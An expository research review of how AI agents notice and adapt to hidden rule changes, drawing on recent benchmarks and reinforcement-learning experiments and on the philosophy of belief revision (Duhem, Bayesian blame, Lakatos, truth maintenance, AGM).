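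Each job has 12 batches of eight cases. Before a batch, the agent can probe the rule by inventing up to 16 cases and seeing what every action would be worth in each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three numbers stops mattering and a different one replaces it, while another matters as much as before but has the opposite effect. In the factory, for example, a falling output trend called for stronger action before the change, and a rising one did afterwards.

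The researchers call their main score "calibrated accuracy", but it doesn't measure the calibration of confidence. It measures how much of the available value the agent obtained, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best choice every time scores 100%:

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\bar p - \bar b}{1 - \bar b}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average value of the agent's choices, with the worst action in each case counting as 0 and the best as 1, and $\bar b$ is the average for random choice. For one work order, the four actions were worth 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33, which become 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0 on this scale. Random choice would average 0.40, so the second-best action would score $(0.57-0.40)/(1-0.40)$, or 28%, and the worst would score below zero.

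The researchers asked each agent which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The second report should drop one number, add one and reverse the direction of another. The F1 score in the table combines the share of an agent's reported changes that were real with the share of real changes that it reported.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per job | Old probes repeated after the change | F1 score for what changed |
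|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 6.3% |

These probes involve no randomness, unlike the key that sometimes jams, so if the same made-up case gets different values in two batches, the rule has changed. An agent could check for a change by repeating a few old probes before each batch, but GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one per job.

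The two weakest models had learned too little before the change for their accuracy to fall much. The accuracy of the other six fell by an average of 27 percentage points in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches it was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. In 36% of jobs across all eight models, the agent's final report was identical to the one it gave before the change. The figure was 66% for GPT-6 Luna and 12% for Gemini.

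### Removing one difficulty at a time

To find out why the agents did badly, the researchers ran every model except Gemini on three variants of the test. One left the rule unchanged, one let the agents keep a full record of the cases they had already judged, and one forced them to probe before every batch.

| Calibrated accuracy | GPT-6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6 Luna | Average of all seven |
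|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 61.9% | 52.9% | 37.7% | 35.1% | 32.7% |
| Rule never changes | 62.5% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 38.0% |
| Past cases kept | 66.6% | 70.3% | 33.8% | 51.5% | 43.0% |
| Forced probing | 54.0% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 31.2% |

The rule change lowered the agents' average score by about 5 points over the whole job, and by more in the part after the change. But they averaged only 38% even when the rule stayed the same, so most of the shortfall comes from trouble learning any hidden rule at all. GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same with and without the change, but it made 99 probes per job when the rule changed and only 57 when it didn't, so it may have made up for the change by probing more.

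Six of the seven models did better when the test kept a record of past cases. The standard test deletes each case and the agent's choice after the batch ends, leaving only the value the agent earned. Many working agents can see their own recent history, so the standard scores probably understate how well these models would do in practice. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, cut its probes from 42 to 17 when it had the record and almost never repeated an old probe, so it may have relied on cases that the change had made obsolete.

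The extra record improved the agents' choices much more than their understanding of the change. GPT-6 Sol's F1 score for identifying what had changed fell from 47.6% to 44.4%, and DeepSeek's fell from 44.5% to 43.7%. An agent with a list of recent cases can do fairly well by copying what worked in similar ones, without working out which number now matters.

Forced probing had roughly the opposite effect. The average number of probes rose from 43 to 63, and five of the seven models got better at saying what had changed (Qwen3.8-27B's F1 score rose from 25.9% to 38.7%). But their choices didn't improve on average, and GPT-6 Sol's calibrated accuracy fell by 8 points.

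### Why agents miss reversals

Agents found it easier to notice that a new number mattered than that a familiar one had changed direction. In 17.7% of jobs they identified the whole replacement but missed the reversal, while in only 4.1% they identified the reversal but missed at least part of the replacement. Even Gemini recovered 74% of the parts of replacements but only 28% of reversals.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after it. The reversals may also be less believable. Three people rated 40 of the jobs for realism, and their ratings were favourable 94% of the time for replacements and 78% for reversals. An agent that has learned that falling output usually means trouble has some reason to require more evidence before concluding the opposite.

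In the factory job, however, GPT-6 Sol had that evidence. After the change, it tried two made-up orders that were identical except that output was falling slightly in one and rising slightly in the other. Authorising overtime, one of the stronger actions, was worth −0.08 with falling output and 0.12 with rising output. Under the old rule, it would have been worth more with falling output. In the next batch, the agent chose the strongest action for an order with sharply falling output, and that action was the worst of the four. Its final report named the right three numbers but still described the effect of output trend in its old direction.

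### Databases, card players and misleading notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer sequences of more realistic work. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer queries, so the agent benefits from remembering how the database is organised. After question 20, the database's owner reorganises it without telling the agent.

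Some of the old knowledge then becomes wrong without causing an error. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one, so a query that worked before still returns a plausible number. In another table, 30% of the original dates disappear. An agent that waits for an error message may never find out that its answers are out of date.

The best system, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22 of a possible 40 points, compared with 8 when it started each question with no memory of the others. Asawa and colleagues also report that agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after being told their answers were wrong. But the scores cover all 40 questions together, so they don't show how much the reorganisation lowered performance or how quickly agents recovered.

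In another task, agents play 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits. The opponent changes four times, and two of the changes bring back an earlier style of play. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of a poker bet) without memory, 115 when it could keep notes, and 340 when it had the full history in its context instead of notes. Five of the twelve systems did worse with memory, although the smaller differences could be chance. Notes about one opponent may have misled the agent about the next, which would fit the researchers' general finding that memory systems introduce outdated beliefs and false generalisations.

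Agents also reacted to changes that hadn't happened. One task asks for five-year sales forecasts for a furniture retailer whose underlying growth rates never change. One agent treated ordinary forecasting errors as evidence that the market had changed. After one round, it decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast steady sales of about 228 a year. A round later, it decided that this was too low and forecast growth of 16% a year, reaching 580, though its overall score had moved only from 0.945 to 0.936.

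Asawa and colleagues separate these two kinds of mistake by measuring stability as how much an agent's memory helps on the first problem after conditions change, and plasticity as how much it helps on the problems after that. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the most stable system. Claude Code and the agents that kept their full history were the most plastic. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) likewise finds that memory systems with high overall scores can differ markedly in how they maintain information that changes.

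Memory can make agents perform worse even when no rules change. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built AgentCL, which arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks so that partial solutions to earlier tasks help with later ones. These sequences revealed differences between memory designs that ordinary task sequences mostly hid. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks held out for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. These results show how well agents reuse what they know, but not whether they notice when it has gone out of date.

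### Changes after the training data ends

A language model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data was collected. An agent should therefore expect some of its beliefs to be out of date, even before it sees a failure. Suppose a library changes its interface about once a year, at unpredictable times. If the training data ended six months ago, the probability of at least one change since then is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. After two years it is 86%. To make this estimate, the agent needs to know today's date, roughly when its data ended, and how often this kind of fact changes. It doesn't need to make the estimate for facts that almost never change, such as the capital of Spain.

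Even a change that came shortly before the cutoff can be hard to learn. If programmers used version 2 of a library for five years and version 3 for one month, the training data will contain far more examples of version 2.

There is little evidence on how well models handle this. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which code models struggled to use functions whose interfaces had changed, and a 2026 finding that agents still have trouble updating stored facts. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events as news arrives in date order. This tests whether agents use new information they receive, but they also have to realise that they should look for more.

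Researchers could test this by giving a model the same coding task several times and changing only the date in its instructions. A model that allows for the passage of time should check library versions more often when the date is two years after its training cutoff than when it is one month after. To test how an agent responds once it finds a change, researchers could follow *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which recommends testing the same ability before the agent learns something, immediately afterwards, and again after a controlled update. A single score at the end of a long history can't show when the agent's knowledge went wrong or whether it recovered.

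### How training can teach or suppress switching

The locked-chest experiments show how an agent might learn to ignore changes. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues first trained small models on a Bayesian player's games. Before reinforcement learning, the models' credences stayed close to the ideal ones, with an average gap of under two percentage points for rules they had seen often.

Reinforcement learning then made them more decisive, usually in the right direction. If a lock changes 30% of the time, the agent should switch to the hammer after one failure. Training raised the share they put on the hammer at that point from 67% to 84%. On new problems, it closed 74 to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

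The result depended on whether the models already tried the hammer at the right time. The researchers made this rarer by adding games to the training data from a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to win. When the data showed the hammer after two failures in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs that trained with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning even cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

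The reason is that this training reinforces attempts that earn more than their group's average. If every attempt at a chest fails, none of them does, and the model learns nothing. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. If a single attempt does this with probability $q$, a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one such success with probability

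$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

Before training began, the researchers could calculate a run's expected number of successful groups by adding up these probabilities over all its groups. Across 400 runs, this number predicted well which runs would learn to switch. One in ten runs learned when the expected number was 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. A budget of 102,400 attempts makes 25,600 groups of 4 but only 400 groups of 256. If 5% of chests have changed, about 20 of the 400 groups involve a changed lock, so the run can't reach 35 successes. The agent learned to switch in only 1 of 10 such runs, but it learned in all 10 when the researchers showed it the same 400 chests eight times each.

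With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the rare switch at the 1-in-232 level, so the 90 failed runs don't prove that it was impossible to learn. Successful runs usually learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine rules in the test and 138 for none.

The figure of 35 almost certainly doesn't carry over to commercial agents. These models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and one kind of change to learn. Even in this simple setting, runs with a lower learning rate needed two to three times as many successful groups. A large language model has also been trained on many accounts of people trying something else when their first attempt failed, so it may start with a much higher chance of switching. The underlying point is more likely to hold, because this kind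 of training can't reward an action that the model never tries.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time when it had a weak association between the obstacle and the usual tool, and 74% of the time when the association was strong. In the small models, by contrast, evidence had the least effect on the rules they had seen least often. OLMo couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to test the effect of reinforcement learning on it.

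### Which explanation fits best?

Too little probing can't be the main cause of the failures in *AdaExploreBench*, because forcing the eight tested models to probe more didn't improve their choices. The models that probed more on their own did score much higher (a correlation of 0.92), but that may be because stronger models are better at both probing and choosing. The agents may still have chosen uninformative probes, but the benchmark doesn't measure this directly.

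If agents hold their hypotheses too firmly, that would explain the unchanged reports, the missed reversals, and why agents in the database task kept their early mistakes. But an agent that never understood the first rule may also give the same report twice, and the weaker models' low scores even when the rules stayed the same suggest that this was common among them. Excessive firmness is a more convincing explanation for GPT-6 Sol, which had learned the factory's original rule correctly and kept part of it after seeing contrary evidence.

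That episode could equally be a failure to use feedback, if the agent saw the two values but didn't work out what they implied. Researchers could separate these explanations by deleting everything the agent learned before the change and asking it to infer the rule from its later probes alone. If it then got the direction right, the old hypothesis had interfered. If it still got the direction wrong, either the probes were uninformative or the agent couldn't interpret them, and comparing it with an ideal learner given the same probes would show which.

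Both problems may come from training that rarely rewarded switching methods. A coding agent trained mostly on projects where the libraries never change would be rewarded for trusting familiar calls. Nobody has shown that this happened to the models in these tests, and agents can also be too quick to see a change, as in the furniture forecasts. Before training an agent, developers could check for this risk by counting how often it already succeeds by abandoning a familiar method that has stopped working.

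## When a prediction fails, which belief is at fault?

An agent that has noticed a failed prediction still has to work out which of its beliefs to correct. Suppose the coding agent patches a bug, runs a test and sees it fail. It expected the test to pass because it believed that its patch was right, that the test was right, that the test ran the new code instead of an old copy, and that the database held the usual data. Philosophers of science would call the belief about the patch the hypothesis and the other beliefs auxiliary assumptions, which the agent needs to draw a prediction from the hypothesis.

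The physicist Pierre Duhem described the problem in 1906. If a hypothesis $H$ and auxiliaries $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ together imply that the test will pass, a failure shows only that

$$\neg(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge A_n),$$

which means that at least one of them is false. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes his comment on a physicist who blames the hypothesis anyway: "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence" in everything else. Worrall notes that Duhem explained this some thirty years before Popper's work on falsifiability. Scientists who follow Popper and name a refuting result in advance must therefore also say which auxiliaries they will treat as settled.

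In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further, claiming that beliefs face observation "as a corporate body", a phrase that Gershman (2019) quotes. Duhem was writing about physics, but Quine included common sense, mathematics and even logic. He held that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision. Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1960 that the first claim doesn't follow from Duhem's argument. Dropping an auxiliary assumption always removes the contradiction, but there may be no credible replacement that explains what happened. An agent still faces a problem if only Duhem's weaker claim is true.

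### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers calculated from Newton's laws. Their calculation assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each kept Newton's laws, dropped that assumption, and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

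In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly on each orbit, faster than Newton's laws predict by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. Le Verrier made the same kind of repair by proposing another planet, later called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without confirming a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the extra 43 arcseconds from general relativity, his new theory of gravity.

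A false auxiliary assumption caused the failed predictions of Uranus's orbit, but the predictions for Mercury failed because Newton's theory itself was wrong. An agent that always protected its best-tested theory, or always gave it up, would therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

### Dividing the blame by Bayes' rule

Bayesians reply that an agent can divide the blame according to its credences. Suppose it has credence 0.9 in a hypothesis $H$ and 0.6 in an auxiliary $A$, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the prediction can't fail. Otherwise it fails with probability 0.5.

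| $H$ | $A$ | Prior credence | Probability of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.23. After a failure, the credence in $H$ is $0.18/0.23$, or 78%, and the credence in $A$ is $0.03/0.23$, or 13%. The failure lowers both credences, but it lowers the auxiliary's far more.

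These results depend on the priors and on how likely the failure is under each alternative. In the table below, the probability of failure stays at 0.5 when both beliefs are false.

| Prior in $H$ | Prior in $A$ | Failure if only $A$ is false | Failure if only $H$ is false | $H$ afterwards | $A$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 78% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13% | 78% |
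| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 26% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 56% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 75% | 17% |

In the third row, a hypothesis with 90% credence falls to 8% because the agent was even surer of the auxiliary. The last row has the same priors, but the hypothesis keeps most of its credence because the failure would be very unlikely if only the hypothesis were false.

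The same arithmetic shows how the failed searches for Vulcan should have counted against Newton. Let $H$ be Newton's theory and $A$ the assumption that no unseen planet is disturbing Mercury, with the credences of 78% and 13% from the first calculation. Suppose each search would find such a planet 80% of the time if it existed. After one failed search, the credence in Newton's theory falls to 51%. After two, it falls to 19%, and the credence that there is no such planet rises to 79%. Astronomers were much slower to give up Newton's theory, with some reason. They started out more confident in it, and they could still blame other auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that there was too little dust near the Sun to matter.

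Until 1915, astronomers also had no good rival theory that predicted the discrepancy. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that the lack of such a rival matters more than the priors. His example, which he first analysed in 1979, is a slow speeding-up in the Moon's apparent motion. Laplace seemed to have derived the effect from Newton's laws, and astronomers counted it as a triumph for the theory. Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the same observations contradicted the prediction. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that tidal friction, which slows the Earth's rotation, was too small to affect the result.

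Dorling estimated their credences at 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary. He took the anomaly to be 50 times less probable if only the theory was false than if the auxiliary was false, which gives the results in the fifth row of the table. He chose 50 because he estimated that only about 2% of the credence given to rivals to Newton's theory belonged to theories that could produce such an effect. Most of the rivals had laws that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, which rules out a steady speeding-up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel tended to predict far too large an effect.

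By contrast, Dorling thinks Marx's theory deserved to lose credibility when workers' living standards rose instead of falling, because rival theories had predicted the rise.

### Are the numbers chosen to suit?

Michael Strevens suggested in 2001 that Bayesians should isolate the part of a failure's effect that comes purely from refuting the conjunction. If every remaining combination makes the failure equally probable, as in the first calculation, this part is the whole effect. The new credence in $H$ is then

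$$P(H \mid \neg(H \wedge A)) = \frac{P(H)\,(1-P(A))}{1-P(H)\,P(A)}.$$

The formula needs only the priors, so nobody can adjust the likelihoods to get the answer they want. But Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that it relies on a much stronger idealisation than it appears to. This can matter a lot. In Dorling's case, the formula would leave the tidal-friction assumption with a credence of 13%, while Dorling's likelihoods leave it with 0.3%. Strevens defended his approach in a reply, but an agent that knows the likelihoods differ has no reason to use the formula.

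Mayo also objects more broadly that Dorling's method is like a homework problem in which the student knows which belief scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that justify it. If the probabilities for the theory and the auxiliary were swapped, the blame would move to the theory. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who used similar numbers for another episode, concluded that the Bayesian model was "essentially correct" because it could reproduce such judgments, but Mayo replies that this shows very little.

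Her reversal requires swapping the likelihoods as well as the priors. If only the priors are swapped, Dorling's likelihoods still put most of the blame on the auxiliary, as the sixth row shows. So the disagreement is mainly about the factor of 50. That factor isn't arbitrary, because Dorling supports it with checkable facts about what the rival theories could predict. Its exact value, though, is a guess about what nineteenth-century astronomers believed. His prior of 0.9 is harder to defend. Mayo cites Abner Shimony's advice to keep credences in specific theories fairly low, leaving more credence for theories nobody has thought of.

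Mayo also distinguishes having positive evidence that the auxiliary is false from being unable to rule that out. She thinks the lunar anomaly alone only left astronomers unable to rule it out, and that they needed a severe test of tidal friction before they could blame it for the anomaly. On her account, an agent can conclude that it doesn't yet know what went wrong. A Bayesian agent could accept much of this by treating its first division of the blame as having low resilience, since two failed searches were enough to reverse it in the Vulcan example.

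An agent can often estimate these probabilities from records instead of choosing them itself. If the coding agent's logs show that 40% of past test runs used an old copy of the code, the agent has a reason to assign a prior of 0.6 to the assumption that this run used the current copy. Without records, it can still use the calculation to find which probability its conclusion depends on and therefore what to check.

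Blaming the wrong belief can lead to the wrong action. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who thinks that patients like the current one live 6 to 12 months with treatment, and that a prediction model was trained on treated patients. The model predicts that this patient will live two months. The clinician could decide that the training data included untreated patients, in which case treatment may still help, or that the treatment works less well than expected, in which case it might be better not to treat. In the paper's simulations, a single mistaken prior could make outcomes worse with the model than without it, even though the simulated clinician reasoned perfectly.

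### Lakatos's test for repairs

The philosopher Lakatos described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known results.

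The repair for Uranus passed this test well. If an unknown planet had been equally likely to be anywhere along the zodiac, the chance of finding it within one degree of the predicted place would have been 2 in 360. The discovery therefore favored Le Verrier's calculation over a blind guess by a likelihood ratio of about 180. Vulcan was also a new prediction, but nobody could confirm it.

The coding agent could apply the same standard to its own excuses. If it blames an old copy of the code, it should predict that the test will pass after a clean rebuild and that, until then, a print statement in the patched function will produce no output. An agent that blames "some temporary problem with the environment" and predicts nothing further is only protecting its belief that the patch works.

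The main criticism is that the verdict comes in hindsight. In 1859, the Vulcan hypothesis looked at least as promising as the Neptune hypothesis had in 1845, since the same method had just succeeded. Lakatos accepted this, and wrote of "the end of instant rationality" in one of his headings. One of his examples is William Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at about 35.5, and results like this counted against the hypothesis for about a century, until physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. The false auxiliary assumption was that a chemically pure sample contains only one kind of atom.

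Paul Feyerabend argued that without a time limit, Lakatos's test can never show that scientists should abandon a programme, because a degenerating one might always recover. Mayo adds that Lakatos himself admitted that scientists can defend any hard core in a progressive way. Howson and Urbach claimed that Bayes' theorem answers the questions Lakatos left open, but Hartmann (2024) doubts that Dorling's Bayesian solution would have impressed him.

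An agent can partly avoid the difficulty by setting a limit in advance. For example, it could question the patch itself after two repairs have led to failed predictions. The limit doesn't guarantee the right answer, but it stops the agent from protecting one belief forever.

### Recording what each belief rests on

An agent can't suspect an assumption it has forgotten making. Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. A program infers that the bird is white, but the bird turns out to be black. The program must give up at least one of the four claims, and logic alone can't determine which.

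Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, stores the reasons for each belief. When two beliefs contradict each other, the program follows their reasons back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one of them. It then withdraws every conclusion that depended on that assumption and has no other support. If the assumption later turns out to be true, the program can restore those conclusions without working them out again.

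Doyle's program keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it, which lets an agent compare several explanations. De Kleer's version also records combinations of assumptions that have led to a contradiction, so it doesn't try them again.

Suppose the coding agent finds that it read a library's version number on the wrong machine. If it recorded the reasons for its beliefs and plans, it can withdraw the claim that the library is at version 3, drop its plan to rewrite forty calls, and keep what it learned from the release notes. Otherwise, it might correct the version number and still rewrite the calls.

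Recording the reasons for each belief fits what Gärdenfors calls the foundations theory, on which an agent should give up any belief that has lost its justification. On the rival coherence theory, the agent doesn't need to remember where a belief came from, and should change as little as it can while staying consistent. This requires less bookkeeping, but the agent may keep a claim after discovering that its only source was worthless. A language model's weights contain no usable list of the reasons for each belief, so an agent has to keep one in an external belief store. The list will be misleading if the agent writes down plausible reasons instead of the real ones.

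### Finding the smallest explanations

Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis shows how to find every minimal explanation for a set of failures. He applied it to faulty devices such as circuits, but it also works for beliefs. The agent first identifies conflicts, which are sets of beliefs that can't all be true given what it has observed.

Suppose an online shop's program relies on three assumptions: the price list is current ($a$), the currency converter works ($b$), and the table of delivery charges is current ($c$). A test of prices in euros uses $a$ and $b$, and fails. A test of delivery charges in euros uses $b$ and $c$, and also fails. The conflicts are therefore $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. An explanation must give up at least one assumption from every conflict, and it is minimal if restoring any one of those assumptions would leave a conflict unresolved.

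| Beliefs given up | Explains the price failure | Explains the delivery failure | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | yes | no | no |
| $b$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $c$ | no | yes | no |
| $a$ and $c$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $a$ and $b$ | yes | yes | no, because $b$ is enough |

Either the converter is broken, or both lists are out of date. The agent can find out which by using the converter to convert an amount whose value in euros it already knows. If the result is wrong, $b$ is false. If the result is right, and a broken converter would have given a wrong one, both lists must be out of date.

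Checking the price list first could leave the question open. If the list is current, the converter must be at fault. If it is out of date, that explains the first failure, but the second could still come from either the converter or the delivery table. (An agent with more possible tests can rank them by expected information gain.)

The explanation with the fewest faults isn't always the most probable. If each assumption has an independent 5% chance of being false, a broken converter alone is 19 times as probable as two outdated lists with a working converter. But if the converter is a well-tested library with only a 0.1% chance of being broken, the two outdated lists are nearly three times as probable. The two outdated lists become even more probable if the same person maintains both and has been on holiday.

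With 20 assumptions, over a million combinations could be false. The agent can skip most of them by considering only combinations that include at least one assumption from each conflict, although in the worst case the number of minimal explanations can still be very large.

### How people repair a causal model

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one beam at a time while the others keep it afloat. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) turns this comparison into a model of how people learn what causes what. An ideal Bayesian would spread its credence over every possible diagram of causes and effects. There are 25 diagrams for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. The model's learner keeps only one diagram in mind and makes small changes to it, such as adding,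 removing or reversing a link. It also chooses tests that settle a question about one part of the diagram instead of reducing its uncertainty about the whole.

One study analysed three experiments in which people fixed some parts of a small system on or off and watched what the other parts did. Participants reported their beliefs about the causes several times during the task, which showed how those beliefs changed. Earlier work had found that people's diagrams of the causes tended to stay the same even when the evidence favoured a different one. When people did change their diagrams, they fitted them to the latest results and neglected earlier results.

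The Neurath's ship model fit people's answers best overall, but people differed considerably. A simpler rule, in which the learner draws a link from whatever they switched on to whatever then came on, also did well. It can't distinguish a direct cause from an indirect one.

Making small repairs saves a lot of computation, but an agent can get stuck when two beliefs have to change together. If a test fails because both the price list and the delivery table are out of date, correcting only one won't make it pass, and the agent might undo a correct repair because it seemed not to help. Unlike the people in these experiments, an AI agent with an external belief store can check each repair against all its earlier results.

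### Do language models blame the auxiliary?

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether language models protect general facts in the way Quine described. They wrote 1,709 items, each pairing a general fact with an observation that contradicts it. One item, for example, describes a young amphibian living on land, although young amphibians live in water. The models, which are now several generations old, did three tasks:

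- In the abduction task, they chose the better explanation of the observation. One option denied the general fact, and the other mentioned a special circumstance, such as the availability of suitable food or shelter on land.
- In the revision task, they chose which statement to revise: the general fact or a statement that there was no such special circumstance.
- In the argument task, they received the fact and the observation and wrote their own conclusion.

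| Answers that protected the general fact | Abduction | Revision | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.3% | 42.8% | 38.4% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |

The first two tasks offer nearly the same choice in different words, yet GPT-4 protected the general fact five times as often in one as in the other. Larger Flan-T5 models protected it more often than smaller ones in the abduction task, but less often in the revision task. The models' choices seem to depend more on the form of the question than on a stable ranking of which beliefs matter most. In the revision task, the models also had to revise a negative statement, which may have confused them. Ten people did the tasks for comparison, five on each, and all five who did the revision task protected the general fact more often than GPT-4 did. With so few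 people, this is only weak evidence of a difference.

Keeping the general fact unchanged isn't always right, either. One of the contradicting observations is a shark in a freshwater lake. Bull sharks do swim in fresh water, so changing "sharks live in oceans" to "most sharks live in oceans" makes the model's belief more accurate.

More recent agents can also hold on to a fact without blaming any auxiliary assumption. When Zhang and Li's agents kept believing a well-known fact about a gene despite data reversed to contradict it, they usually didn't mention the conflict, so a user would have had no reason to check the auxiliary assumptions.

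## How much of the old beliefs should be kept?

When an agent gives up a false belief, it also has to decide how many of its other beliefs to give up. If the coding agent learns that a library function has a new interface, it should stop believing that its old calls work but keep its beliefs about the rest of the library. Logicians have studied this choice mostly within a theory called AGM, after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

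### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM deals with sentences an agent accepts, not with credences. The agent's beliefs form a belief set $K$, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. No real agent can work out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the belief set as what the agent is committed to believing. The theory has three operations:

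- Expansion, $K+p$, adds the sentence $p$ and everything that then follows. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and enough other beliefs that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

$$K*p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

The agent first gives up its belief that $p$ is false, if it has one, and then adds $p$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists six basic postulates for revision, where $\mathrm{Cn}$ stands for all the logical consequences of a set:

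| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = \mathrm{Cn}(K*p)$ | The new belief set contains all its consequences |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | The agent adds only what follows from its old beliefs and $p$ |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If $p$ contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
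| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K*p = K*q$ | The wording of $p$ makes no difference |

Two more postulates together imply that if $q$ is compatible with $K*p$, then revising by "$p$ and $q$" gives the same result as revising by $p$ and then adding $q$.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example of conflicting beliefs. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots (here meaning born in the same country). It infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then it learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil.

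To make room for this, the agent looks for the largest sets of its old beliefs that don't rule it out. If we consider only the three original beliefs, there are three such sets, each with two beliefs. The agent can choose one set, or keep only what several equally good sets have in common. If it can't decide whether to give up Pedro's birthplace or the claim that the men are compatriots, it keeps only John's birthplace. AGM calls this method partial meet contraction. A revision satisfies the six postulates exactly when the agent can produce it this way.

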